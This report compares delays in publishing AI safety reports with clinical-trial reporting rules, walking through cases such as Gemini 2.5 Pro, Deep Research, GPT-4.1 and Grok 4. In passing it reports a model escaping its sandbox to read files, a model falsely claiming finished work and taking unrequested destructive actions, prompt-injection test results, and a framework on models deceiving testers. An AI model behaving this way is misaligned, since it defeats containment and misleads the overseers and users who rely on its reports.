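# Late safety reports for AI models, and what research on clinical trial reporting suggests about deadlines

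## Safety reports, trial registries and how delay is measured

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, and most of the leading companies publish an account of the tests. OpenAI and Anthropic call this document a system card, and Google calls it a model card. Here, "safety report" means either one. A safety report usually comes out on the day the model is released, but sometimes it comes out weeks later or is never published. The release date is the first day people outside the company can use the model, even if it is labelled "preview" or "experimental".

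Medicine has a similar problem, which researchers have studied for much longer. The companies, universities and hospitals that run clinical trials often publish their results late or not at all. In 2007 the United States set a legal deadline for reporting the results of many trials. A public database shows when each trial ended and when its results appeared, so researchers can count who met the deadline.

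### What a safety report contains

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. It has test results in seven areas: catastrophic risks under the company's own safety policy, ability to carry out cyberattacks, responses to harmful requests, safety when the model acts as an agent (doing tasks with tools rather than only answering), alignment (roughly, whether the model does what its developer and users intend), the model's welfare, and general capabilities.

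Much of this is scores, but some is judgement. Anthropic concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low", up from an earlier "very low". It also disclosed that an outside tester had seen the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself.

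Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) gives an overview of limitations, mitigations and safety performance, but the company publishes its full evaluation results in separate safety reports. Anyone measuring Google's delay therefore has to choose between the publication date of the model card and that of the safety report.

A safety report can also change after publication. OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026 and published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) the same day. Six days later it revised the alignment section and removed a chart it thought was confusing. On 22 September it corrected the scores on HealthBench, a set of health evaluations, because it had misconfigured the earlier run. It also added an appendix on two more models that day, and a week later it added another on a line of always-on agents. OpenAI keeps a dated log of these changes, so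 outsiders can tell the original from the revisions.

Developers, commentators and governments all have reasons to read the cards. Google writes its cards partly for developers who build products on the model. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews each major release, wrote in *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* that the cards now come so often that he concentrates on what has changed. Governments have few other sources. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test their models. It describes publishing pre-release test results in a card as common practice, though most of what companies do to manage risk remains voluntary.

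### What a trial registry is

A trial registry is a public database where the people running a trial enter their plan at the start (trial registration) and post a summary of their results at the end (results reporting). The main American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000 under the National Library of Medicine and held more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, according to Califf, Cutler and colleagues (2025) in *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*.

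Registration records what a trial is meant to find out. The sponsor, the organisation responsible for the trial, enters the design, the treatment, the number of participants, who is eligible, the key dates and every primary and secondary outcome measure (what the trial will measure to judge the treatment). Zarin, Tse and colleagues (2016) explain in *Trial Reporting in ClinicalTrials.gov* how specific an outcome measure has to be. The sponsor must give the metric, such as change in blood pressure, and the time point, such as three months, rather than just "blood pressure". If the sponsor later reports the six-month figure instead, a reader can see the switch.

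US law allows a trial to be registered up to 21 days after the first participant enrols. Medical journals are stricter, and may refuse to publish a trial that wasn't registered before the first participant enrolled, according to the editors' policy as given in slides on the website of COGR, an association of research institutions.

The sponsor enters results in tables that show how many people started and finished in each group, their characteristics at the outset, the result for each primary and secondary outcome, and the harms: all serious adverse events, any other adverse event that affected more than 5% of a group, and deaths from any cause. The sponsor also submits the full trial protocol and the statistical analysis plan. The US health department considered requiring a narrative summary but decided against it. Staff at the National Institutes of Health check each entry for obvious errors,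 such as a mean participant age of 624 years (an example from Zarin and colleagues), but must post it within 30 days even if problems remain, with a disclaimer.

### The one-year rule

The deadline comes from the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA), which covers "applicable clinical trials". Researchers in these trials must assign people to a treatment rather than just observe them, and the treatment must be a drug, biological product or medical device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. The trial must also have a US connection, such as an American site. The law excludes phase 1 drug trials, which are small and early, and feasibility studies of devices. Califf and colleagues describe a preliminary FDA analysis in which fewer than 15% of registered studies begun between January 2017 and January 2023 appeared to meet the criteria.

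If the law covers a trial, its results are due within one year of the primary completion date, the day researchers collect the last data for the primary outcome. The deadline is the same whether or not a journal has accepted the paper.

Sponsors can postpone the deadline in some cases, most importantly for products that the FDA has not yet approved for any use. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), the sponsor must certify before the original deadline that it intends to keep developing the product. Results are then due 30 days after the FDA approves the product for a use the trial studied, or 30 days after the sponsor has left its application withdrawn for 210 days, and no later than two years after the certification. A similar deferral exists for new uses of approved products, and a sponsor can ask for more time for "good cause".

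If a trial's primary completion date is 1 March 2024, its results are due by 1 March 2025. If the sponsor files a certification on 1 February 2025, the deadline moves to 1 February 2027, barring a further extension. The two years run from the certification, not from the end of the trial, so a sponsor that files just before the original deadline gets close to three years in all.

Deferral has mattered more since January 2017, when regulations took effect that require sponsors to report results for unapproved products too. The original law required results only for products that the FDA had approved for at least one use, so the registry could have no results for a drug that failed. eCFR's *For which applicable clinical trials must clinical trial results information be submitted?* shows that the 2017 rule was still in force in August 2026.

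### Four different failures

When people complain that a developer did not publish its safety results, they can mean several things, and it is worth keeping them apart.

The developer may publish its report late or not at all. A delay does not by itself show whether the tests took place. In April 2025, when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was already public without a model card, the company told Fortune (2025) that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Until a report appears, readers cannot tell whether it is late or will never be published.

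A report can also be thin, meaning that it appears on time but leaves out information a reader would need. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards and found that more than 90% had the technical categories of information, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half. Deciding what counts as thin requires a standard. Trial sponsors have a legal list of tables to fill in. For AI, researchers have proposed lists for particular areas, such as *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) for chemical and biological evaluations. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* offers a looser test, which is whether an outsider can follow the reasoning from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards, then to the remaining risk.

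The last failure is a report on a different version of the model from the one the public gets. Developers save many snapshots of a model during training, and they may test it with or without its safeguards. There can be good reasons to test a different version. Anthropic often tests models without the extra safeguards to show what the underlying model can do, and it states which version it used each time. The problem arises when readers can't tell which version was tested, or when the company updates the product and leaves the old results up. Google had to add a footnote to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* model card renaming the March 2025 version so that readers would not confuse it with the May one. The template in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) has a field for the model's name and version near the top.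 Trial sponsors already have to describe a treatment in enough detail to distinguish it from similar ones.

Checking dates is enough to find missing or late reports, but someone has to read a report to tell whether it lacks detail or covers the wrong version of the model.

### How to measure delay

The reporting lag is the number of days from the trigger, the event that starts the count, to the report's publication. In an invented example, ten AI models came out more than a year ago, and each report was due on the day its model was released.

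| Model | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days from release to report | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 90 | none | none | none |

Seven of the ten reports eventually came out, three of them on time. With all ten models as the denominator, the ever-reported share is 70% and the on-time share is 30%. Counting only the published reports would give an on-time share of three in seven, or 43%.

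The median lag is the figure people are most likely to get wrong, because the obvious method leaves out models with no report. H, I and J have gone more than a year without one, so their lags are unknown but certainly longer than the seven known lags (0, 0, 0, 10, 20, 40 and 90 days). With all ten models included, the median is halfway between the fifth and sixth values, 20 and 40, which is 30 days. Using only the seven known lags gives a median of 10 days, a third of the correct figure.

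Taking the median of only the known lags can also make delays look shorter when a developer never publishes a report. Suppose the developer of model G had never published its report, which had a lag of 90 days. The known lags would then be 0, 0, 0, 10, 20 and 40 days, and their median would fall from 10 days to 5, even though one more model would have no safety report. The median over all ten models would still be 30 days.

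Real counts have a further complication, since some models are new. Say J came out only 15 days before the count. Nobody can call its report missing for good; all we know is that its lag is longer than 15 days. Statisticians call such a case censored, and the standard tool for it is the Kaplan–Meier estimator. The analyst goes through the days in order and works out what share of models still lack a report:

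- On day 0, three of ten models get a report, which leaves 70% without one.
- On day 10, one of the remaining seven gets a report: 70% × 6/7 = 60%.
- On day 15, J drops out of the calculation, because nobody has observed it for longer. Five models remain.
- On day 20, one of those five gets a report: 60% × 4/5 = 48%.

Day 20 is the first day on which fewer than half of the models lack a report, so the estimated median lag is 20 days. This is shorter than 30 days because J might still get its report soon, but twice the median for published reports alone.

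All of these figures depend on having the right dates. If a model starts as a public preview and becomes a full product two months later, delay can be measured from either date, and a report that is late by the first may be on time by the second. The report's publication date can also be hard to find. The November 2026 list on Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page gives only update dates, and no date at all for the Gemini 1.0 and 1.5 cards, so a reader can't work out the original lag from it. Trial registries supply the dates for trials, but analysts still have to exclude trials with a valid deferral, because their results are not yet due.

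### How the two fields differ

| | Clinical trials | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before sale | Drugs need it | Most models do not |
| Event that starts the clock | Completion of the trial | Release of the model |
| Public plan before testing | Sponsors register trials in advance | Developers usually publish no plan |
| Who has to report | Thousands of trial sponsors | A few leading developers |

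A drug company that wants approval must show its evidence to the FDA, regardless of what it makes public. The regulator may therefore have already seen results that are late to appear in the registry. An AI developer, by contrast, generally decides for itself when a model is ready for release.

The two clocks also start at different stages of a product's life. A trial's clock can start years before the drug goes on sale, and it runs even if the drug is never sold. A clock that starts at an AI model's release leaves out internal deployment, the period when the company's own staff are already using the model, and it never starts for a model that is never released.

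Advance registration lets outsiders list missing trial results. For AI, they can list the models that were released, but not the tests that a developer planned or ran and then left out of its report. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) describes pre-registration, the practice of publishing a study plan beforehand, as "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". That study pre-registered its own main comparisons, so the practice is possible, but *Reproducibility* (2025) points out that AI research venues do not require it.

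Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated a framework for managing the risks of their most advanced models. With so few developers, one company can change the statistics for the whole field. If one developer had made four of the ten invented models, its reporting habits alone could change the on-time share by 40 percentage points.

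## AI models released before their safety reports: the cases

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said it beat rival models on common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Google published nothing about safety tests that day. The model was free for anyone to use, according to the timeline in *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* by PauseAI, a campaign group that wants binding AI regulation.

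On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told the technology news site TechCrunch that Google had not yet published a model card because the release was "experimental", a limited rollout to collect feedback before the finished product. Doshi said Google had already run safety tests and would publish the card when the model went into full production. But TIME later reported that a few days before Doshi's comments, Google had opened the model to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people, to get it "into more people's hands asap".

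Google published the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card on 16 April, 22 days after release, when it changed the model's label from "Experimental" to "Preview". PauseAI considers the two versions essentially the same model. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, counted six pages, and TIME counted eight, with only a brief section on safety tests. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". He said it lacked results from red-teaming, in which testers try to trick a model into producing dangerous output such as instructions for a bioweapon. Bankston suspected that Google had not finished its tests, but said it might have finished them and held back the results until the model was available to all users.

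On 28 April, 34 days after release, Google added a 17-page document detailing specific evaluations. Google concluded that the model had made "significant" but not yet dangerous progress in areas including hacking. It mentioned outside testers but did not name them. Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* that Google published a still longer report in late June.

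The lag is 22 days, 34 days or about three months, depending on how much a document must contain to count as the safety report. Google DeepMind now gives only the date of the model card's last update, 27 June 2025. Mistaking that for the publication date would give a lag of 94 days.

On 29 August PauseAI published an open letter from 60 British parliamentarians, who called the delay a "failure to honour" Google's international commitments. They asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a set timeline, and to name the government bodies and other outsiders who test each model. In April a Google spokesperson had called the idea that the company broke a promise "inaccurate", and in August the company again said it was fulfilling its public commitments.

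### What the companies had promised

Google's denial rests on two documents, and neither of them gives a date for publishing a safety report.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight voluntary commitments that Google and other leading companies made in July 2023. In the sixth, they agreed to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports should include the safety evaluations the company ran, the model's important limitations and the results of adversarial testing. The nearest thing to a deadline is in the introduction, which describes a duty to make products safe "before introducing them to the public" and says this means testing them and making the results public. A reader could take that as a promise to publish before release, but the sixth commitment does not repeat that promise.

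The scope is also unclear. The commitments apply to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. If "current" means July 2023, most large models released since then are probably covered. If it means the day of each new release, a model isn't covered when a stronger one is already available. Gemini 2.5 Pro would be covered under either reading if Google's benchmark claims were right, and Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, thought it almost certainly was.

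The second document comes from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Sixteen companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, again agreed to "publicly report" their models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. They also promised "public transparency" about how they assess risks, except where this would increase risk or reveal more sensitive commercial information than the benefit justified. They agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments take part in the assessments.

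Under the Seoul text, companies had to publish a general safety framework by the next summit, in France, and to assess each model's risks before deploying it. Neither document set a deadline for publishing test results, which is why the parliamentarians' request for a set timeline made sense. A company could test a model before release, publish the results months later and still comply with the letter of both.

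PauseAI's narrower complaint, that Google did not disclose whether the government had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, is harder for Google to answer. In April 2025 Fortune asked Google whether the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had examined the model. Google did not answer, and PauseAI found no mention of government testing in the reports that followed. Google did not disclose the institute's access until August, more than five months after release, when it told TIME that the institute had received the model only after the public had it. Google also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as outside testers. The promise to explain the role of outsiders has no deadline either, but Google had published several documents by then and could have included the answer in any of them.

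### Deep Research

On 2 February 2025, seven weeks before the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI launched Deep Research for subscribers to its $200-a-month Pro plan without publishing a system card. Deep Research searches the web and writes a long report with citations. It ran on an early version of o3, a model OpenAI had not yet fully released.

A day later OpenAI added a note to its launch post, *Introducing deep research* (2025). OpenAI said it had tested the underlying model, rated it "Medium" risk on its own scale, and would publish a system card "when we widen access to Plus users", who pay $20 a month. It published the card and widened access on 25 February, 23 days after launch, according to Willison's *Deep research System Card* (2025). TIME gives 22 days.

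OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) came out more than three weeks after Pro subscribers began using the tool, but it was much fuller than Google's first card. One section covers prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page and the model follows them instead of the user's. In one set of tests that included images, the attack worked in 18.5% of 27 attempts before OpenAI added its defences and in 2.6% of 38 afterwards. OpenAI warned that real attacks might be more advanced than its tests. It also disclosed that an outside tester had used the tool to find the social media channels of a group with a history of promoting violence.

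There is a reasonable case for OpenAI's approach. The company wrote that it used the weeks before the wider release for more human and automated testing of selected risks, so a report on launch day would have contained less. A few Pro subscribers got the tool first, but most customers got it together with the report. Still, OpenAI could have published a shorter report on 2 February and added to it later, as it did in 2026 with GPT-6 Astra. The commentary *We're in Deep Research* called the launch "strongly against the spirit" of the White House and Seoul commitments. Brundage, quoted there, regretted the lack of even a brief discussion of red-teaming.

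### GPT-4.1

On 14 April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a family of models aimed largely at programmers, and did not plan to publish a system card, or safety report, for it. A spokesperson told TechCrunch, "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model ..." (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025).

OpenAI argued that its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks. Those two models came out on 16 April, two days after GPT-4.1, and OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) is also dated 16 April. Since OpenAI could prepare a card for both models that week, it could presumably have prepared one for GPT-4.1.

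GPT-4.1 was weaker than o3, but that does not show how risky it was. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that OpenAI advertised it as more capable than GPT-4o, an older model whose safety evaluation had found some risks below the company's threshold for withholding a release. Without a report, outsiders could not check whether GPT-4.1 was also below that threshold. Writing a full report for every small variant would be wasteful, so a company has to decide which models need one. OpenAI made that decision itself and announced it only after the release.

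On 14 May, 30 days after launch, OpenAI opened the Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page that included results for GPT-4.1. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* quotes the company as calling the hub's contents "a subset" of its safety results. When it announced the hub, OpenAI also described system cards as sharing safety metrics "at launch".

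### Grok 4 and its successors

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, the date given on Microsoft's *Grok 4* page. It published no safety report and gave no reason. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, asked the company whether a card existed or was on its way and got no reply. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, wrote on X that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at the rival company Anthropic, called the omission "reckless". xAI had not signed the White House commitments, but it had signed the Seoul ones.

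xAI eventually published the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), which has a "last updated" date of 20 August, 42 days after the model's release. That figure is less certain than the ones for Google and OpenAI, because an earlier version may have existed and because TIME reported on 29 August that xAI had still not released a safety report for Grok 4. Either TIME missed the card or xAI put it online later than the date on it.

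In the card, xAI sorts the risks into malicious use and loss of control. One test measures how often the model refuses harmful requests. xAI sends the model single messages that break the company's safety policy, and a second model classifies each response as helping or refusing. xAI used the same test in later cards.

Those later cards came more promptly, at least for a while. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) is dated 19 September and describes tests made before release. Its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) is dated 17 November, the month that model came out. The *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) followed on 7 April, but a version history in *Grok 4.20 pushes xAI’s truth-first bet*, on a little-known news site, dates a beta of that model to February. If that is right, the public had the beta for at least five weeks before the card, but counting the card as late would require better evidence.

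The next case came exactly a year after Grok 4. Forkast, a trade news site, reported that the company, by then also trading as SpaceXAI, launched Grok 4.5 on 9 July 2026 with no model card or safety benchmarks. Forkast contrasted this with OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6, which described the model claiming to have done work it had not done and taking destructive actions that users had not asked for. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* is now available, and it warns against using the model for high-stakes decisions in medicine, law or finance without human oversight. The card is undated, so the length of any delay is unknown. Forkast is the only source for the claim that the card was missing at launch.

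### GPT-5.4 Pro

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026. It published a system card the same day, but the card covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking and not Pro, the stronger model. Comparing only release and report dates would miss this gap, because the lag would be zero.

The evidence for that comes mainly from OpenAI's own launch figures. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* ("SOTA" means state of the art), Mahajan and a co-author (2026) compared these figures with those of competing models. Pro scored 83.3% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, against 77.1% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 68.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It also led on finding information on the web. Mahajan and the co-author expected it to lead on tests of virology knowledge too, but this was a guess because OpenAI had published no such results.

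They had found the problem by accident. While preparing another study, they spent $6,000 running a set of biology tests on the earlier GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking, and noticed unusually high scores. They looked for OpenAI's own figures to compare but found none, because GPT-5.2 Pro had no card either. They estimated that for about two months, until Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, the best available model for some biology tasks with dangerous uses had no public safety evaluation.

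A later correction to the post weakens its case. "Pro" is probably the Thinking model with extra software that runs several attempts at a problem and picks the best, rather than a separate model. Others had already complained about the missing card for o3-pro. A commenter on the post suggested OpenAI could argue that its software should not need a separate test if it has shown that the underlying model is safe even when outsiders build their own software around it.

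OpenAI's handling of GPT-5 weakens that defence. The company ran its biological evaluations on the Pro version as well, because the extra computing could raise the scores and the model was already near a risk threshold. The authors could not find out whether it did the same for GPT-5.4 Pro. They thought a catastrophe very unlikely, largely because OpenAI has other safeguards, such as filters for requests about weapons. But they object that users buy the whole system and pay much more for it because it performs better, while nobody outside OpenAI can see how much better it is at dangerous tasks.

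### What Google has published since

Google told Fortune in April 2025 that it would publish a more complete safety report "once per model family". Bankston worried that this would leave out fine-tuned versions, which get further training for work such as coding and can behave quite differently from the original model.

Google DeepMind's list has cards for Gemini 3.5 Flash (last updated on 19 May 2026), Flash-Lite (21 July) and the audio models (26 August). These are also update dates, so the lag between each model's release and its card is unknown. The list has no row for a Gemini 3.5 Pro.

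Google also writes some cards as additions to earlier ones. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card, from August 2026, refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for more on known limitations and acceptable uses. This avoids repetition and may help Google publish quickly when it releases a new Flash model every month or so. But a card published promptly may then contain little new information, and readers have to check whether the old statements still apply to the new model.

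Google used the "experimental" label before the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.0 Pro has no card on the list, and Google notes at the foot of the page that it released the model "as an experimental model only". Under the policy Doshi described, a model that stays experimental would never need a card.

### Reports that came out on time

OpenAI published several safety reports at launch during the same months, so the late reports that get news coverage don't show that companies usually publish late. Two days after the Deep Research card, OpenAI released GPT-4.5 as a "research preview", and its *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) is dated 27 February, the day of the release. A company can therefore publish a report at launch even when it calls the release a preview. OpenAI also released o3 and o4-mini with a card in April. On 17 July, while Fortune was reporting on the missing Grok 4 card, it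 published its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), for a product that combined Deep Research with a tool for operating websites.

TIME also contrasted Deep Research with GPT-5, whose report came out on the day of release. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* focuses on two models and includes evaluations of the others in an appendix. OpenAI could have covered GPT-5.4 Pro in the same way. GPT-6 Astra's system card came out on the same day as the model, in September 2026.

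### How labels move the deadline

| Release | First public | First report | Lag | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research | 2 Feb 2025 | 25 Feb 2025 | 23 days | Card due when access widened |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 Mar 2025 | 16 Apr 2025 | 22 days | "Experimental" release |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 Apr 2025 | No card; some results 14 May 2025 | – | "Not a frontier model" |
| Grok 4 | 9 Jul 2025 | Card dated 20 Aug 2025 | 42 days | None given |
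| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 Mar 2026 | Card for GPT-5.4 Thinking only | – | None found |
| Grok 4.5 | 9 Jul 2026 | Card undated | Unknown | None found |

The reports on Deep Research and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both more than three weeks late, counting from when the public first got access. Neither was late by the companies' own standards. OpenAI counted from the day Plus subscribers got Deep Research, and published its report that day. Google published its first card on the day it changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's label from "Experimental" to "Preview", which was earlier than Doshi had promised. For GPT-4.1, no report was due by OpenAI's standard, because the company had decided that the model did not need a card. In each case the company chose the label without needing anyone outside to agree that it fitted.

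These cases can't be used to estimate how often reports are late, because that requires a count of all releases, including the ones nobody complained about. Reporters and campaigners do not choose their cases at random. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that his group had concentrated on Google because it was nearby; Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Other gaps get little attention, and the people who wrote about GPT-5.4 Pro found the gap in its reporting through an expensive mistake.

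The cases also do not show that a late report harmed anyone. In the closest case, users noticed soon after Grok 4's release that the model searched for Musk's opinions before answering political questions. When asked for its surname, it searched the web and answered "MechaHitler", a name from a viral meme. xAI said it had investigated and changed the model's instructions. A report on launch day might have warned users, but only if xAI had tested for this behaviour and disclosed what it found. Better testing could have prevented the problem even without a report.

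## How often AI developers publish safety results at launch

In 2026 the California research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 releases made between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine leading Chinese developers: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. The developers published safety results at or before launch for nine of the releases (1.1%), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), a summary of a Reuters story on the review.

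### The count of 857 Chinese releases

SemiAnalysis counted only specific published results that it could tie to a particular version of a model, according to Antipov (2026) in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей*. The results could cover harmful answers, ways around the model's restrictions, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. A company's general promise to develop AI responsibly would presumably not qualify.

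| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Results at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Results after launch | 16 | 1.9% |
| Results, but timing unexplained | 6 | 0.7% |
| Apparently some disclosure, but no matched result | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

The rows with six and 13 releases come from subtraction. SemiAnalysis matched results to 31 releases. Nine of those results were early and 16 were late, which leaves six unexplained. Another 13 releases were in neither the matched group nor the 813 with nothing, and they probably had some safety information that did not fit the rule. Even if all six unexplained results had come out on time, the on-time share would be 1.8%.

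Among the 16 results published late, the median delay was 42 days and the longest was 349 days. A median delay for all releases cannot be calculated, because far more than half had no report when the count ended.

The 3.6% figure for models with any matched result could still rise, because some of the newest models may yet get one. A model released in early September 2026 had been public for less than two weeks when the count ended. The 1.1% can't rise in the same way, because any report published now for a model already on the market is late.

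The early results were also patchy. Only four of the nine launch documents covered behavioural safety (how the model responds to users), and Antipov mentions only three that tested whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological threats. The launch document for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closest to a proper assessment of those dangers.

Old models do not seem to explain the low figures, although few companies anywhere published safety reports for language models in 2021. Developers have released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, only since late 2024. Yet 93% of the Chinese ones had no published safety results, only slightly below the 94.9% for all releases.

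### What counts as a release

The 1.1% figure depends heavily on what counts as a release, which neither Antipov nor China Economic Review defines. The 857 releases average 95 per company in under six years, even though DeepSeek, Moonshot and StepFun were founded only in 2023, so the total almost certainly includes many small variants of the same model.

Developers often release a model as a family, with several sizes and separate versions for chat, coding or images. If a company releases ten variants in one family and publishes safety results only for the largest, its reporting share is 10% when counted by variant and 100% when counted by family. Counting by variant makes the company look negligent, but counting by family doesn't show that nine of the models have no results of their own.

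If the average model family had ten releases, the 857 releases would make up about 86 families. Even if the nine launch results all came from different families, only about 10% of families would have had any results at launch. That figure would reach half only if the average family had about 48 releases. The exact percentage is therefore unreliable, but the finding that these companies usually launch models without published safety results holds under any sensible way of counting.

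Counting variants separately is still defensible, since a card for one variant can leave out a stronger one, as with GPT-5.4 Pro. A good count would include figures for both releases and families, and list the variants each report covered.

SemiAnalysis's review included no American or European companies, so it can't show that Chinese developers report less often than others. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades the safety practices of companies from all three regions. It gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and France's Mistral, one company from each region. Anthropic had the best overall grade, partly for its relative transparency. These are expert grades covering many practices, so they don't show how many of a company's models came with a safety report.

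### Results that only the regulator sees

A model released without published safety results may still have been tested extensively. Chinese developers file safety assessments with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* reports more than 6,000 filings. A company must submit a report of over 100 pages on its training data and security measures and have a list of at least 10,000 blocked terms in 31 risk categories, including political sensitivity, violence and discrimination. ChinaTalk, citing the Wall Street Journal, says the process also includes asking the model 20,000 to 70,000 test questions.

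The Chinese government has evidence about AI models that the public lacks, as the FDA does when trial results it has already seen are reported late. Much of the Chinese evidence, though, concerns whether a chatbot will say something forbidden. Antipov notes that China does not require developers of the most advanced models to test for dangerous capabilities. A standards committee, TC260, published a framework in September 2026 that discusses models deceiving their testers and escaping from closed environments, but it sets no binding thresholds.

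The 813 releases therefore include an unknown mix of models that nobody tested, models tested mainly for forbidden content, and possibly models that a company tested thoroughly in private. The difference hardly matters to a user deciding whether to rely on one of them, because the user has no results to read in any of these cases. It matters a great deal for policy, because a disclosure deadline could get companies to publish results they already have, but a company that has run no tests would first have to run some.

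### What developers leave out of the reports they publish

SemiAnalysis asked whether results existed and when. Other researchers have started from published reports and looked at what is in them.

The largest of these studies, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), scored 186 reports that developers published when they released a model. Each report received a score on seven subjects: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. Many of the 1,302 scores reflected little or no reporting. The researchers describe developers' own reporting as sparse and often superficial, and found that it was declining on bias and environmental impact.

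They also gathered 248 sources published after release. Outsiders wrote 211 of these, developers wrote 17 about their own models, and 20 came from developers who reported on both their own and other companies' models. Outside evaluators covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously than the developers had.

Part of that gap in rigour may come from how Reuel and colleagues searched. For outsiders, they included only peer-reviewed papers and leaderboards (public rankings of models), while for developers they also included blog posts and press releases. A peer-reviewed paper should look more rigorous than a press release. The search is less likely to explain the difference in coverage, because a developer could have mentioned bias in any of those formats.

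It is hard to tell from these sources whether developers' own reports get fuller with time, which is the usual argument for letting them publish late. Only 37 of the later sources contain a developer's results for its own models, which is few to compare with 186 release-day reports. Developers also choose which models to return to. If they return mainly to the models they have most to say about, the later reports will be fuller on average even if waiting doesn't improve a report.

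Outsiders can't fill every gap, however long they have, because only the developer knows where its training data came from, how much it spent building the model and how it treated its moderators. In interviews, developers told the researchers that such disclosures get low priority unless they help sell the product or a rule requires them.

The study provides little information about catastrophic risks. Reuel and colleagues excluded joint evaluations with bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute because those evaluations deal with subjects like biosecurity. They also disclose that some of the study's many co-authors had worked on models or evaluations in the sample, and say they applied the same procedure to all of them.

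The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by Bommasani and colleagues, covers more topics but fewer companies, scoring developers on 100 indicators that run from the data used to build a model to what happens after release. Reuel and colleagues point out that its 2024 edition covered 14 models and treated risk evaluation quite coarsely, for instance by checking whether a developer had reported any evaluation of unintentional harm. In the 2025 edition, disclosure after deployment was among the industry's weakest areas.

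*AI Transparency Atlas*, the review of 100 model cards in which safety-critical categories often appeared less than half the time, has a different limitation. It covers only models that have cards. Where developers release models without cards, as they nearly always did in the Chinese sample, the share of all models that come with safety-critical information must be lower than the review's figures.

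### Whether the report still describes the product

A developer can publish a full report on launch day and then change the product. Companies retrain models, rewrite the hidden instructions that steer them, adjust the filters that block harmful requests, and redirect some users' questions to a different model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects what users see but that the company doesn't publicly tie to a named version and date.

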